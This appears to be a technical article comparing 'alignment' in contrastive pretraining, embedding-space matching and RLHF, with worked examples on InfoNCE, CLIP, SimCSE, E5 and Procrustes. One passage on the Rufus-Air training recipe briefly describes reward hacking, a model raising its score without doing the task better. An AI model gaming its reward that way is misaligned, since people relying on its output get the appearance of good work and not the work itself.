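# Contrastive pretraining and unsupervised embedding alignment compared with RLHF as ways to align language models

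## What "alignment" means in each case, and how language models are trained

Researchers use the word "alignment" for three machine-learning procedures: contrastive pretraining, unsupervised embedding alignment and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contrastive pretraining teaches a neural network to turn related items, such as a photograph and its caption, into similar lists of numbers. Unsupervised embedding alignment looks for a way to translate one network's lists into another's without examples of which items correspond. RLHF starts with a language model that can already write and uses people's judgements of its replies to change which replies it tends to write.

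The prompt "How do I politely decline a meeting?" shows how much these senses of "alignment" differ. A useful reply would be "Thank them for the invitation, say you can't make it, and offer to read the notes afterwards." A rude reply on the same topic would be "Tell them their meetings are a waste of your life." An off-topic text would be "The Danube rises in the Black Forest and empties into the Black Sea." A system can set the Danube sentence apart by its topic alone, but to prefer the useful reply to the rude one, it needs some information about what the person asking wants. We therefore need to find out whether each procedure changes what a model writes, and where its information about what people want comes from.

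### Tokens, embeddings and replies

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Politely" might be one token or two ("polite" and "ly"), depending on the model. As Laubrock (2026) describes in *Represented but misread*, the model computes an internal state for every position in the sequence at each of several dozen layers. Each state can use information from earlier positions but not later ones, and the answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer.

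An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a network assigns to an item such as a word, a sentence or an image. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) give the example of "cat" as [0.1, −0.4, 0.5, …], with "kitten" pointing in a similar direction and "truck" in a very different one. The numbers mean nothing on their own. Training starts from random values, so running the same algorithm twice on the same data gives "cat" two different vectors, but "cat" keeps its position relative to all the other words.

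The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies the two vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings often have a thousand entries or more, but this example uses two, with invented numbers. The meeting prompt has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the useful reply (0.6, 0.8), the rude reply (0.96, 0.28) and the Danube sentence (−0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine equals the numerator. The prompt's similarity is 0.96 to the useful reply, about 0.94 to the rude reply, and 0 to the Danube sentence.

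An encoder is a network that outputs an embedding. Given the meeting prompt, it returns a vector rather than a written reply. A search engine could use that vector to find pages about turning down invitations.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. It outputs a probability for every possible next token, and it writes by repeatedly picking one and adding it to the text. Given the meeting prompt, it may produce decent advice, since the web contains plenty. It may also continue with "How do I reschedule a meeting? How do I leave one early?", because lists of questions are ordinary text too.

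"Policy" is the term from reinforcement learning for a language model seen as a probability distribution over whole replies. The probability of a reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

π(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

If the model gives "Thank" a probability of 0.2 after the prompt, and "them" a probability of 0.5 after "Thank", then replies that begin with "Thank them" have a total probability of 0.1. Changing what a model writes means moving probability from some replies to others.

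An encoder and a language model differ in their output and training, but one network can do both jobs. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (Muennighoff, Su and colleagues, 2024) presents one such network, GritLM. To make an embedding, GritLM averages its final internal states over the input text, which gives a vector of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version. To generate text, it passes its states through one more component, the language modelling head, which predicts the next token. Each output has its own loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce). Embeddings use a contrastive loss, which rewards scoring a query's true partner above other candidates, and text generation uses the ordinary next-token loss.

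### Four uses of one word

To align is to bring one thing into agreement with another, so Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, ask what has to agree with what in each use of the term. The answers distinguish four uses that often appear together in work on embeddings and language models.

Preference alignment means making a model's behaviour agree with what people want or judge better. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the common formulation, that AI systems should act in accordance with human preferences, values or intentions. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained with RLHF, used the word this way. Jha and colleagues quote its remark that models with untruthful, toxic or unhelpful output "are not aligned with their users". They class this as task reliability, meaning that the system does what we want it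 to do, and distinguish it from the larger aims of avoiding damage to society and preventing future systems from pursuing goals against human interests. They argue that progress on one aim can set back another. *Constructive Alignment* criticises even the narrow version, because preferences change and because a test of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

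Embedding alignment matches two sets of vectors. Two encoders trained separately will put "cat" in unrelated places, so a map, often little more than a rotation, is used to carry one space onto the other and make corresponding items coincide. Some methods start from a short bilingual dictionary, while unsupervised methods start with no pairs and use the patterns within each space. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of work "bridging" and notes that the two systems typically stay fixed during it. A perfect map would carry the meeting prompt's vector in one space to its vector in the other without changing any model's reply.

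A third, more technical use comes from the theory of contrastive training, which works with positives (items that belong with a given item) and negatives (items that don't). In Wang and Isola (2020), *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, "alignment" is the closeness of positive pairs, such as two crops of the same photograph. For an encoder f they measure it as

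L_align = E[ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α ], with α > 0,

the average distance, raised to a chosen power, between the embeddings of the two members of a positive pair. Lower is better, and a perfectly aligned encoder gives both members the same vector. An encoder that sent every input to one point would also pass this test while being useless, which is a reason to want the second property they study, uniformity, the even spread of embeddings over the sphere of unit-length vectors. The formula is silent about what ought to count as a pair. That decision rests with whoever assembles the data, and if they paired the meeting prompt with the rude reply, training would pull those two together just as readily.

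Researchers also speak of alignment when two models, or a model and people, agree about which things are similar. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) scored vision models by how often their embeddings picked the same odd one out as people did. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) mostly used the rank correlation between the model's similarities for all pairs of images and people's. The 2022 paper found that scaling up models trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, made them better classifiers but did not consistently bring their similarity judgements closer to people's. The 2024 paper increased the agreement by training models further. Neither measure tests preference. People and a model may agree that the rude reply and the useful reply are similar, since both are about getting out of a meeting, regardless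 of which reply people prefer.

Muttenthaler and colleagues group the measuring, bridging and increasing of such agreement under representational alignment, and discuss RLHF separately as a form of behavioural alignment. They allow that behavioural agreement can be treated as a special case of representational agreement, because behaviour comes from a representation and a mapping from that representation to an output. But a difference in behaviour may come from the representation, the mapping or both. Two systems with very different internal workings can also behave identically, just as two sorting algorithms return the same sorted list.

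Laubrock's experiments show how much can depend on the mapping. He compared six base models with their post-trained versions (post-training is everything that turns a base model into an assistant). For every model, simple classifiers that read its internal states could label negated statements as true or false almost perfectly. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. The models' internal states also contained the information needed to tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones, but post-training made their answers on this task worse on average. The German texts can't be shared, so others can exactly repeat only the negation test. Together, these results count against the assumption that a model with the right information in its representations will answer correctly.

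### How a chat model gets made

Chat models begin with next-token prediction, not contrastive pretraining, which is mainly used to make encoders. A well-known example is CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model for images and text, whose contrastive objective brings the embeddings of pictures and their descriptions together. Even GritLM began with next-token prediction. Muennighoff and colleagues took two existing language models, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral, and added the contrastive loss only during fine-tuning.

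The usual order for a chat model has four stages:

1. Pretraining has the network predict the next token across a very large body of ordinary text, and the result is a base model.
2. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, continues next-token training on examples of instructions with good replies.
3. Preference training uses judgements of which of two replies is better, and makes the model more likely to write the better kind.
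4. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has the model attempt problems in areas such as mathematics and code, and reinforces the attempts that pass an automatic check.

The meeting prompt could appear in the second stage with the useful reply as the text to imitate. In the third stage, it could appear with both the useful and the rude reply, and a label marking the better one. It doesn't fit naturally in the fourth stage, because no simple program can verify that a refusal is polite.

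Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few models with every training stage open to inspection. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data aimed at skills such as mathematics and code, and then on long documents. They then used instruction tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model) and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. For the 32-billion-parameter model, building the base took about 47 days and the remaining stages took about nine. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so the boundary between a base model of this kind and an assistant is less clear than in the definitions.

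*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the losses used at each training stage for a small version of OLMo 2, the previous generation. Midtraining uses cross-entropy, which penalizes the model for giving the actual next token a low probability. Instruction tuning uses the same penalty but counts only the assistant's tokens. The next stage uses a DPO loss, and the last uses a policy gradient, which raises the probability of outputs that a verifier scores well. All of these act on the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, and none has a term for the distance between two embeddings.

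The order of stages can vary. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe that begins with instruction tuning on about nine million examples, then uses reinforcement learning for reasoning, code, instruction following and tool use, and ends with RLHF. The team put RLHF last to limit reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to raise its score without doing the job better. Automatic checks on mathematics and code are harder to game than a judge's opinion of open-ended writing, so the stages that use those checks run early and the model trains against the judge as briefly as possible. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%, still below the 60.3% of the original developer's own chat version. The team used no new human annotation, so the "human feedback" in RLHF can be indirect.

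The Amazon project did use an encoder to keep test questions out of the instruction-tuning data. The team embedded the training examples and the mathematics and knowledge problems from their benchmarks, then manually checked every example with a high cosine similarity to a test problem. This found 42 contaminated pairs beyond the 26 that a search for shared phrases had found. The encoder helped the team choose the chat model's training examples, but the training itself used token probabilities as usual.

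## How contrastive training produces embeddings

Contrastive training teaches an encoder to pick out an item's true partner from a list of candidates. The encoder can do this only by placing the vectors of partners closer together than those of mismatched items, so learning to match also produces useful embeddings.

### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of positive pairs, for example three questions and their answers. The question about politely declining a meeting comes with the useful reply, "How do I reschedule a meeting?" comes with "Suggest two other times when you're free", and "Where does the Danube end?" comes with the sentence about the Black Sea. The encoder turns all six texts into vectors, and the training program takes the cosine of every question with every answer. Partway through training, the cosines might look like this (the numbers are invented):

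| | Useful reply | Two other times | Black Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a meeting? | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Reschedule a meeting? | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Where does the Danube end? | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal of the similarity matrix, and every other entry is a negative. Nobody has to collect these negatives separately, because each question is also paired with the answers to the other questions in the batch. A large batch therefore yields many comparisons from relatively few encodings. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so each step produced over a billion cosines from 65,536 encodings.

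The program then treats each row as a multiple-choice question. It divides the cosines by a temperature τ, a small positive number, and applies a softmax, which exponentiates each entry and divides it by the row's total to give probabilities. With τ = 0.1, the first row becomes 8, 6 and 1. The exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 3, so the useful reply gets a probability of 2,981 / 3,387 = 0.88. The row's loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the true partner's probability, so the loss here is −ln 0.88 = 0.13. With τ = 0.05, the same cosines give a probability of 0.98 and a loss of 0.02.

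Averaged over the batch, this is the InfoNCE loss, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) named in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*:

L = −(1/K) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(xᵢ, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(xᵢ, yⱼ)) ], with s(x, y) = cos(f(x), g(y)) / τ

K is the number of pairs in the batch, and therefore the number of candidates for each item. xᵢ is the i-th item (a question in the example), and yᵢ is its true partner. The index j runs over all K candidates, including the true one. The encoders f and g produce the vectors for the two sides and may be the same network. s is the score, and log is the natural logarithm. An encoder that scores all candidates the same has a loss of log K, which is 1.10 for three candidates and 10.4 for CLIP's batch.

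The temperature matters because cosines lie between −1 and 1. Without it (τ = 1), even a perfect encoder with a cosine of 1 for the true pair and −1 for the other 32,767 candidates would give the true partner a probability of only about 0.0002. Scaling the vectors to length 1 also matters because, as Wang and Isola point out, a network could otherwise make its probabilities arbitrarily sharp just by making the vectors longer.

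In the last part of the step, the program computes the gradient, which it uses to change the encoder's weights to lower the loss. For a candidate with probability pⱼ, the derivative of the row's loss with respect to its cosine is pⱼ/τ if it is a negative and (pⱼ − 1)/τ if it is the true partner. In the first row this gives about −1.2 for the useful reply, 1.2 for the rescheduling answer and 0.008 for the Black Sea candidate. The program moves against the gradient, so it raises the first cosine and lowers the other two. It pushes the rescheduling answer away about 150 times as hard as the Black Sea candidate, and at τ = 0.05 the ratio grows to about 22,000. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives most easily confused with the true partner.

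CLIP also applies the loss to the columns, where each answer is matched to its question, and averages the row and column losses. In the example, the average loss is 0.06 for the rows and 0.11 for the columns. The column loss is higher because the rescheduling answer is almost as similar to the question about declining (0.6) as to its own question (0.7), which is harder to see from the rows.

### What the encoder learns to score

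We can work out the best possible score without knowing anything about the encoder. Suppose that for an item x, one candidate comes from p(y | x), the distribution of x's true partners, and the other K − 1 come from p(y), the distribution of partners in general. The true partner is equally likely to be in any position. Given all the candidates, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the i-th is the true one:

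p(yᵢ | x) Πₗ≠ᵢ p(yₗ) / Σⱼ [ p(yⱼ | x) Πₗ≠ⱼ p(yₗ) ]

Dividing the top and the bottom by the product of all the p(yₗ) leaves

[ p(yᵢ | x) / p(yᵢ) ] / Σⱼ [ p(yⱼ | x) / p(yⱼ) ]

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The softmax has the same form as this expression, with exp(s(x, y)) in place of each ratio, so the two match when exp(s(x, y)) is proportional to p(y | x) / p(y). The factor of proportionality may depend on x, because it cancels between the top and the bottom. The optimal score, in the notation of *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021), is therefore

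s*(x, y) = log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ] + c(x)

where c(x) can be any function of x alone. The number of candidates has dropped out. The free term means that the score can rank answers to one question, but the score of one question's best answer isn't necessarily comparable with another's. A loss that covers both rows and columns removes most of this freedom, since the leftover term then has to depend on x alone and on y alone, and so must be a constant.

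The ratio differs from the probability that a language model learns. Suppose "It depends" follows one question in a hundred, whatever the question, while the useful reply follows the meeting question once in a thousand times and other questions once in a million. A language model trained on these pairs would give "It depends" ten times the probability of the useful reply after the meeting question. Ignoring c(x), the contrastive score would be log 1 = 0 for "It depends" and log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 for the useful reply. The score measures how strongly two items are associated in the training pairs, so a reply that is equally common after every question doesn't score higher for being common.

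### The mutual-information bound

The average of log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ] over true pairs has a name, the mutual information I(X; Y). It measures how much one member of a pair tells us about the other. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the InfoNCE loss puts a floor under it:

I(X; Y) ≥ log K − L

Their derivation used an approximation, which Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) removed in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. The loss can't be negative, so the lower bound on mutual information can't exceed log K, however good the encoder is. With three candidates, the maximum is 1.10 using natural logarithms, or about 1.6 bits using base 2. With CLIP's 32,768 candidates, it is exactly 15 bits. If the two sides of a pair share more information than that, the loss can't be used to measure how much more.

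The InfoNCE bound is loose even when the true mutual information is below the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) derived a tighter limit on the InfoNCE estimate in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. If the true value is 2 bits, the estimate is at most 1.19 bits with four candidates, although log₂ 4 is 2, and at most 1.93 bits with 64. The limit stays below the true value for any finite number of candidates.

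Two results count against the explanation, often drawn from the bound, that contrastive training works by making the vectors share as much information as possible. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) showed that maximizing a tighter bound can give worse representations. Ryu and colleagues then fixed the estimator by adding a "none of these" option for lists without a true partner, which removes the free term in the score. Their version estimated mutual information much more accurately, but the embeddings were no better at later tasks. They conclude that the benefit comes from learning the ratio p(y | x) / p(y) in a structured form, as a comparison between two vectors, rather than from estimating the information accurately.

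### Closeness and spread

Wang and Isola instead describe where the vectors end up. They study an encoder f with M negatives per item and show that, as M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) E[ f(x) · f(y) ] + E_x[ log E_x′[ exp(f(x) · f(x′) / τ) ] ]

where x and y are a positive pair, and x and x′ are two items picked independently. The first term is at its lowest exactly when the closeness of positive pairs is perfect. The second term is large when unrelated items have similar vectors, and the best arrangement for it is an even spread over the sphere, provided the encoder can produce one. The difference from the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so four times as many negatives roughly halve it.

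They measure the spread as

L_uniform = log E[ exp(−t ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²) ], with t > 0

with lower values for a more even spread. The exponential is there for a reason. An encoder that put half of all items at the north pole and the other half at the south pole would have an average dot product of zero, the same as a perfectly even spread, although it could only tell two kinds of item apart. The exponential penalizes the crowding at each pole. For points on a circle with t = 2, the measure is 0 if they all coincide, about −0.7 if they sit at two opposite poles, and about −1.6 if they are evenly spread.

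The two properties conflict. If the positives are crops of a finite set of photographs, perfect closeness gives every crop of one photograph the same vector. This leaves only as many points as photographs, and a finite set of points can't cover a sphere evenly, so training has to compromise. Wang and Isola examined such a compromise by training encoders to place small images on a circle. The contrastive encoder kept positives close while spreading the images more evenly than either an untrained encoder or one trained on class labels. They also trained encoders directly on the two measures, with no contrastive loss, and got results that were as good or better on later tasks. This supports their account better than the agreement between the measures and performance alone, because it shows that closeness and spread are enough to produce useful embeddings.

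### Where the pairs come from

The information the vectors encode depends on the pairs. Training keeps features that paired items share with each other but not with other items, because these make matching easier, and tends to remove features that vary within a pair, because these make matching harder. If each positive pair were a photograph and its black-and-white copy, colour would not help with matching, and the encoder would learn to ignore it.

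The choice of negatives also matters, as van den Oord and colleagues found with recorded speech. They trained a network to pick out what came a moment later in a recording, and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the speech sounds from the network's internal vectors. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time when all the negatives came from other recordings by a mix of speakers, and 64.6% of the time when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. With other people's voices as negatives, the network can probably often find the true partner by recognizing the voice, so training does less to make it learn the speech sounds.

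#### The same sentence twice

The simplest source of pairs is a single sentence. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) creates pairs this way using dropout, a standard training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero. The network encodes each sentence twice with different values set to zero, and the two slightly different vectors form a positive pair. The other sentences in the batch are the negatives. Gao and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model that fills in missing words, this way on a million sentences from Wikipedia.

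The small random difference turns out to be essential. With the same values switched off both times, the two vectors are identical and their cosine is always 1, so training can only push sentences apart. The spread still improved in this case, but sentences that people rated as nearly equivalent drifted apart as well. The score on a benchmark of sentence similarity fell from 82.5 to 43.6. (The score is 100 times the rank correlation between the model's similarities and people's ratings.)

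Gao and colleagues also kept BERT and the loss and changed what counted as a positive. Some versions used natural language inference data, in which annotators had read a sentence and written one that must be true given the first, one that might be true and one that is definitely false:

| Positive pair | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| The same sentence with different dropout | 82.5 |
| The sentence and a copy with one word deleted | 75.9 |
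| The sentence and the next one in the text | 67.1 |
| The sentence and one that must be true | 84.9 |
| The sentence and one that might be true | 82.9 |
| The sentence and one that is false | 77.6 |
| The sentence and one that must be true, with the false one as an added negative | 86.2 |

The score changes by almost 20 points depending on the training pairs. Even contradictions work fairly well as positives, probably because a sentence and its contradiction are usually about the same thing. The best version uses contradictions as negatives, so its data include an explicit human judgement that the two sentences belong apart.

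#### Images and captions

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. To collect them, they searched for images whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 search terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs per term. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together from random weights, and made the temperature a trainable parameter with a starting value of 0.07.

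In early experiments, a network trained to write each picture's caption learned to recognize the ImageNet categories three times more slowly than a simpler network that only predicted which words the caption contained. Replacing that prediction with the contrastive objective made learning another four times more efficient. Many different captions could go with one picture, so much of the training of a network that predicts the exact words goes toward differences unrelated to the picture. The contrastive task only requires the network to identify which caption belongs to each picture.

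CLIP classifies a photograph by embedding it and a supplied list of category names, then picking the name whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. It can only choose names from that list. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on.

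#### Text pairs mined from the web

For text, the easiest pairs to collect are adjacent passages. Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used these in *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*, which describes OpenAI's text embeddings of that year. They found that contrastive training alone was not enough to produce useful representations, so they started from GPT models of up to 175 billion parameters, already trained to predict text. The embedding is the model's final-layer state at a marker for the end of the text.

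The largest of these encoders beat BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, at finding web passages, scoring 22.7 against 18.4. On sentence similarity it scored only 71.1, well below the 79.8 of the far smaller SimCSE. Neelakantan and colleagues suggest that "similar" has no single meaning, and ask whether "Jack loves Jill" is similar to "Mary loves chocolates". Their model may have learned a different notion of similarity from the benchmark's. When they trained it further on natural language inference pairs, its score rose to 80.3, which supports this explanation.

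E5, a family of text encoders from Microsoft, relies on more carefully chosen pairs. In *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected 1.3 billion pairs, including Reddit posts with comments, questions with upvoted answers, Wikipedia section titles with passages, and scientific titles with abstracts. They trained a first model on all the pairs, used it to rank each pair's passage against a million random ones, and kept the pair only if its passage ranked in the top two. This left about 270 million pairs. The filter works because a network trained on noisy data tends to learn the clean examples before it memorizes the errors.

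Wang and colleagues trained E5 on the filtered pairs with a temperature of 0.01 and batches of 32,768. On 15 public search datasets, the largest version averaged 44.2, against 41.7 for BM25. They report that E5 was the first model to beat BM25 on this benchmark without labelled data. E5 still did much worse than BM25 on some datasets, including one of arguments about controversial questions, where the largest version scored 19.8 and BM25 scored 36.7.

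A further stage trained E5 on labelled search data and natural language inference data with "hard" negatives, which are wrong answers that look right. It also trained E5 to imitate a slower network that reads the query and the passage together. The average score across the 15 tests rose to 50.0, though two of the tests drew on the same datasets as the training.

Hard negatives also change what the score measures. If the negatives come from a distribution q(y | x) of plausible mistakes, the derivation above still holds with q(y | x) in place of p(y), and the best score becomes log [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ] plus a term that depends only on x. The encoder then has to learn what separates right answers from plausible mistakes, and matching the topic no longer helps much. The bound on mutual information doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the negatives come from p(y).

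### Building a current text embedder

The strongest text embedders of 2026 mostly start from language models, as OpenAI's did. *Bekko Embedding* (2026), an article about making such models smaller, lists Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and pplx-embed-v1-4b among the larger ones. The usual method keeps the language model's body and uses a vector from its internal states as the embedding. The contrastive loss has no term for predicting the next token, so it does nothing to preserve the model's ability to write.

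*Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes a recipe with three stages, using a loss modelled on that of Qwen3-Embedding:

1. Contrastive pretraining on a broad mixture of pairs uses the other items in the batch as negatives. Questions have to stand apart from other questions as well as from the wrong documents, and documents from other documents. The loss leaves out negatives that look like false ones. Without this check, two people asking the same question in one batch would cause training to push each question away from a perfectly good answer.
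2. Retrieval fine-tuning uses hard negatives. From here on the team no longer uses the rest of the batch, and each query comes with its own group of eight candidates.
3. Multitask fine-tuning, also with groups of eight, adds classification, clustering and sentence similarity to retrieval.

The training data combine open and private datasets, and the team's contracts prevent it from disclosing the private ones, so outsiders can't fully repeat the work. Log K doesn't limit the quality of the embeddings. With eight candidates it is only 3 bits, yet developers still choose groups this small for the final stages, where the difficulty of the negatives matters more than their number.

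Language models can now generate the training pairs, so the pairs don't have to come from text that people wrote side by side. Qwen3-Embedding combines large-scale unsupervised pretraining with fine-tuning on data generated by the Qwen3 language models, according to the summary in *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026). When a language model writes a question for a passage, it determines what counts as a match, so whatever it has learned about the questions people ask can pass into the embedder through the pairs.

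Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small*, released in February 2026, is one of the leading small embedders and has 677 million parameters. Jina AI started with the base model Qwen3-0.6B-Base and trained it with task-specific contrastive losses and distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the embeddings of a larger one, here Qwen3-Embedding-4B. It handles more than 119 languages and texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

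Jina AI reports an average of 71.7 on the second English version of MTEB, a standard collection of embedding tests, and 67.7 on MMTEB, its multilingual successor. It says these are the highest scores among multilingual embedders with fewer than a billion parameters. MMTEB covers more than 500 tasks in over 1,000 languages. In the first comparison of models on MMTEB, the best public model across languages was a fairly small descendant of E5, which scored higher than embedders built on much larger language models.

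These averages combine different kinds of measurement. In the original MTEB, as Wang and colleagues describe it, classification is scored by how many labels are correct, retrieval by the order of the top ten results, and sentence similarity by rank correlation with people's ratings. A score of 71.7 is therefore not a percentage of correct answers. Small differences between models may also be due to chance. *MTEB-PT* (2026) tested 93 embedders on Brazilian Portuguese and found differences larger than chance would explain between about 79% of all pairs of models, but not among the top six.

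## How two embedding spaces are matched without paired examples

Embedding alignment means finding a map from one encoder's space to another's. If some items are already paired across the two spaces, a short calculation gives the best rotation. Unsupervised methods have to infer the map from the shapes of the two spaces, and so far this works much better between two text encoders than between an image encoder and a text encoder.

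### Fitting a rotation to known pairs

Suppose two encoders have embedded the same n texts. The first encoder's vectors form the rows of a matrix X, and the second encoder's vectors form the rows of Y, in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix W that brings the rows of XW as close as possible to those of Y:

minimize ‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

The condition limits W to rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. A map that could also stretch the space might fit the known pairs better, but it would distort the similarities between other items.

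The solution takes three steps. Since W doesn't change lengths, multiplying out the squared distance gives

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WᵀXᵀY)

where only the last term depends on W. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it equals the total of the dot products between the mapped vectors and their partners. The next step is to factor XᵀY by singular value decomposition into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then becomes tr(ZΣ), with Z = VᵀWᵀU. Z is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when Z is the identity matrix. This gives

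W = UVᵀ

The meeting prompt had the invented embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the useful reply had (0.6, 0.8). Suppose, for example, that a second encoder gives them (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Then XᵀY has the rows (−0.96, 1) and (−1, 0.96), and UVᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a quarter turn. The same map carries the Danube sentence from (−0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, −0.6), although that sentence wasn't one of the pairs. Two pairs are enough to determine the map in two dimensions, but in 768 dimensions many rotations fit a handful of pairs equally well.

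### What shape alone can settle

Geometry can replace paired examples if the two embedding spaces have nearly the same shape and that shape isn't too symmetrical. A triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 fits on its copy in only one way, because each corner lies between a different pair of sides and can be identified by their lengths. A square fits on its copy in eight ways, four by rotation and four more after flipping it over, so its side lengths aren't enough to determine which corners correspond.

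The four texts about meetings and the Danube have a shape of this kind. Each has a different set of cosines with the other three:

| Text | Cosines with the other texts |
|---|---|
| Meeting prompt | 0.96, 0.94, 0 |
| Useful reply | 0.96, 0.80, 0.28 |
| Rude reply | 0.94, 0.80, −0.35 |
| Danube sentence | 0.28, 0, −0.35 |

If the second encoder's space is a rotated copy of the first, the cosines between its vectors are the same as in the first. Someone with four unlabelled vectors from the second encoder could therefore work out which one belongs to the rude reply by comparing their cosines with those from the first encoder.

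Real spaces are harder to match. Their shapes agree only approximately, and the two collections usually contain different texts, so an item may have no exact partner. The number of possible matchings also grows from 24 for four items to about 2.7 × 10³² for 30. Finally, we start with neither a map between the spaces nor a matching of their items, though a good version of either would make the other easy to find.

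### Translating words without a dictionary

Much of the early work tried to translate words by matching the embedding spaces of two languages. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) used adversarial training to find an initial map from one space to the other, for example from English to Spanish. A small network called the discriminator learns to distinguish Spanish word vectors from mapped English ones, while training also adjusts the map to make the discriminator misclassify them. If the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two, the mapped English vectors cover the same regions as the Spanish ones.

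The method then builds a provisional dictionary from frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages. Procrustes turns this dictionary into a new map, which gives a better dictionary, and the process repeats. The nearest neighbour needs some care, because a few "hub" vectors lie close to almost everything. Conneau and colleagues corrected for hubs with this score:

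CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(xW, y) − r(xW) − r(y)

Here, r is a vector's average cosine with its nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose "cat" has a cosine of 0.70 with the hub "cosa" (thing) and 0.66 with "gato" (cat), and that r is 0.65 for "cosa" and 0.45 for "gato". Matching by plain cosine would pair "cat" with "cosa". Without the r term for "cat", which is the same for both candidates, the corrected score is 0.75 for "cosa" and 0.87 for "gato", so "cat" is paired with "gato".

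Søgaard and colleagues (2018) reported in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* that this approach failed on distant languages. It assumes that the two word spaces have approximately the same shape, but they found that even English and German depart from this. Only one of the ten samples they compared for English and Spanish had matching structure in both languages.

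Word translation methods can also use information that a collection of sentences or images lacks. *A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs* (2020) notes that the adversarial method draws directly on word frequencies, and some other methods start from symbols that both languages share, such as digits. Paired examples may not be scarce. *Robust Cross-lingual Embeddings from Parallel Sentences* (2019) argues that the growing supply of translated sentences justifies revisiting methods that use them.

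Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, did without the discriminator and searched for the matching and the map together:

maximize Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ (xᵢW · yⱼ)

In the matching T, the entry Tᵢⱼ is how much of item i goes to item j. For a fixed map W, finding the best T is a standard assignment problem, and for a fixed T, Procrustes gives the best W. A program can alternate between these two steps, but from a poor start it may settle on a wrong answer that neither step can improve. When both were followed by the dictionary-based refinement, the matching method translated words significantly better than adversarial training.

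### Comparing similarities inside each space

Gromov-Wasserstein matching avoids the need for a starting map by never comparing a vector from one space with a vector from the other. It uses only the similarities within each space:

maximize Σᵢⱼₖₗ Tᵢⱼ Tₖₗ (xᵢ · xₖ)(yⱼ · yₗ)

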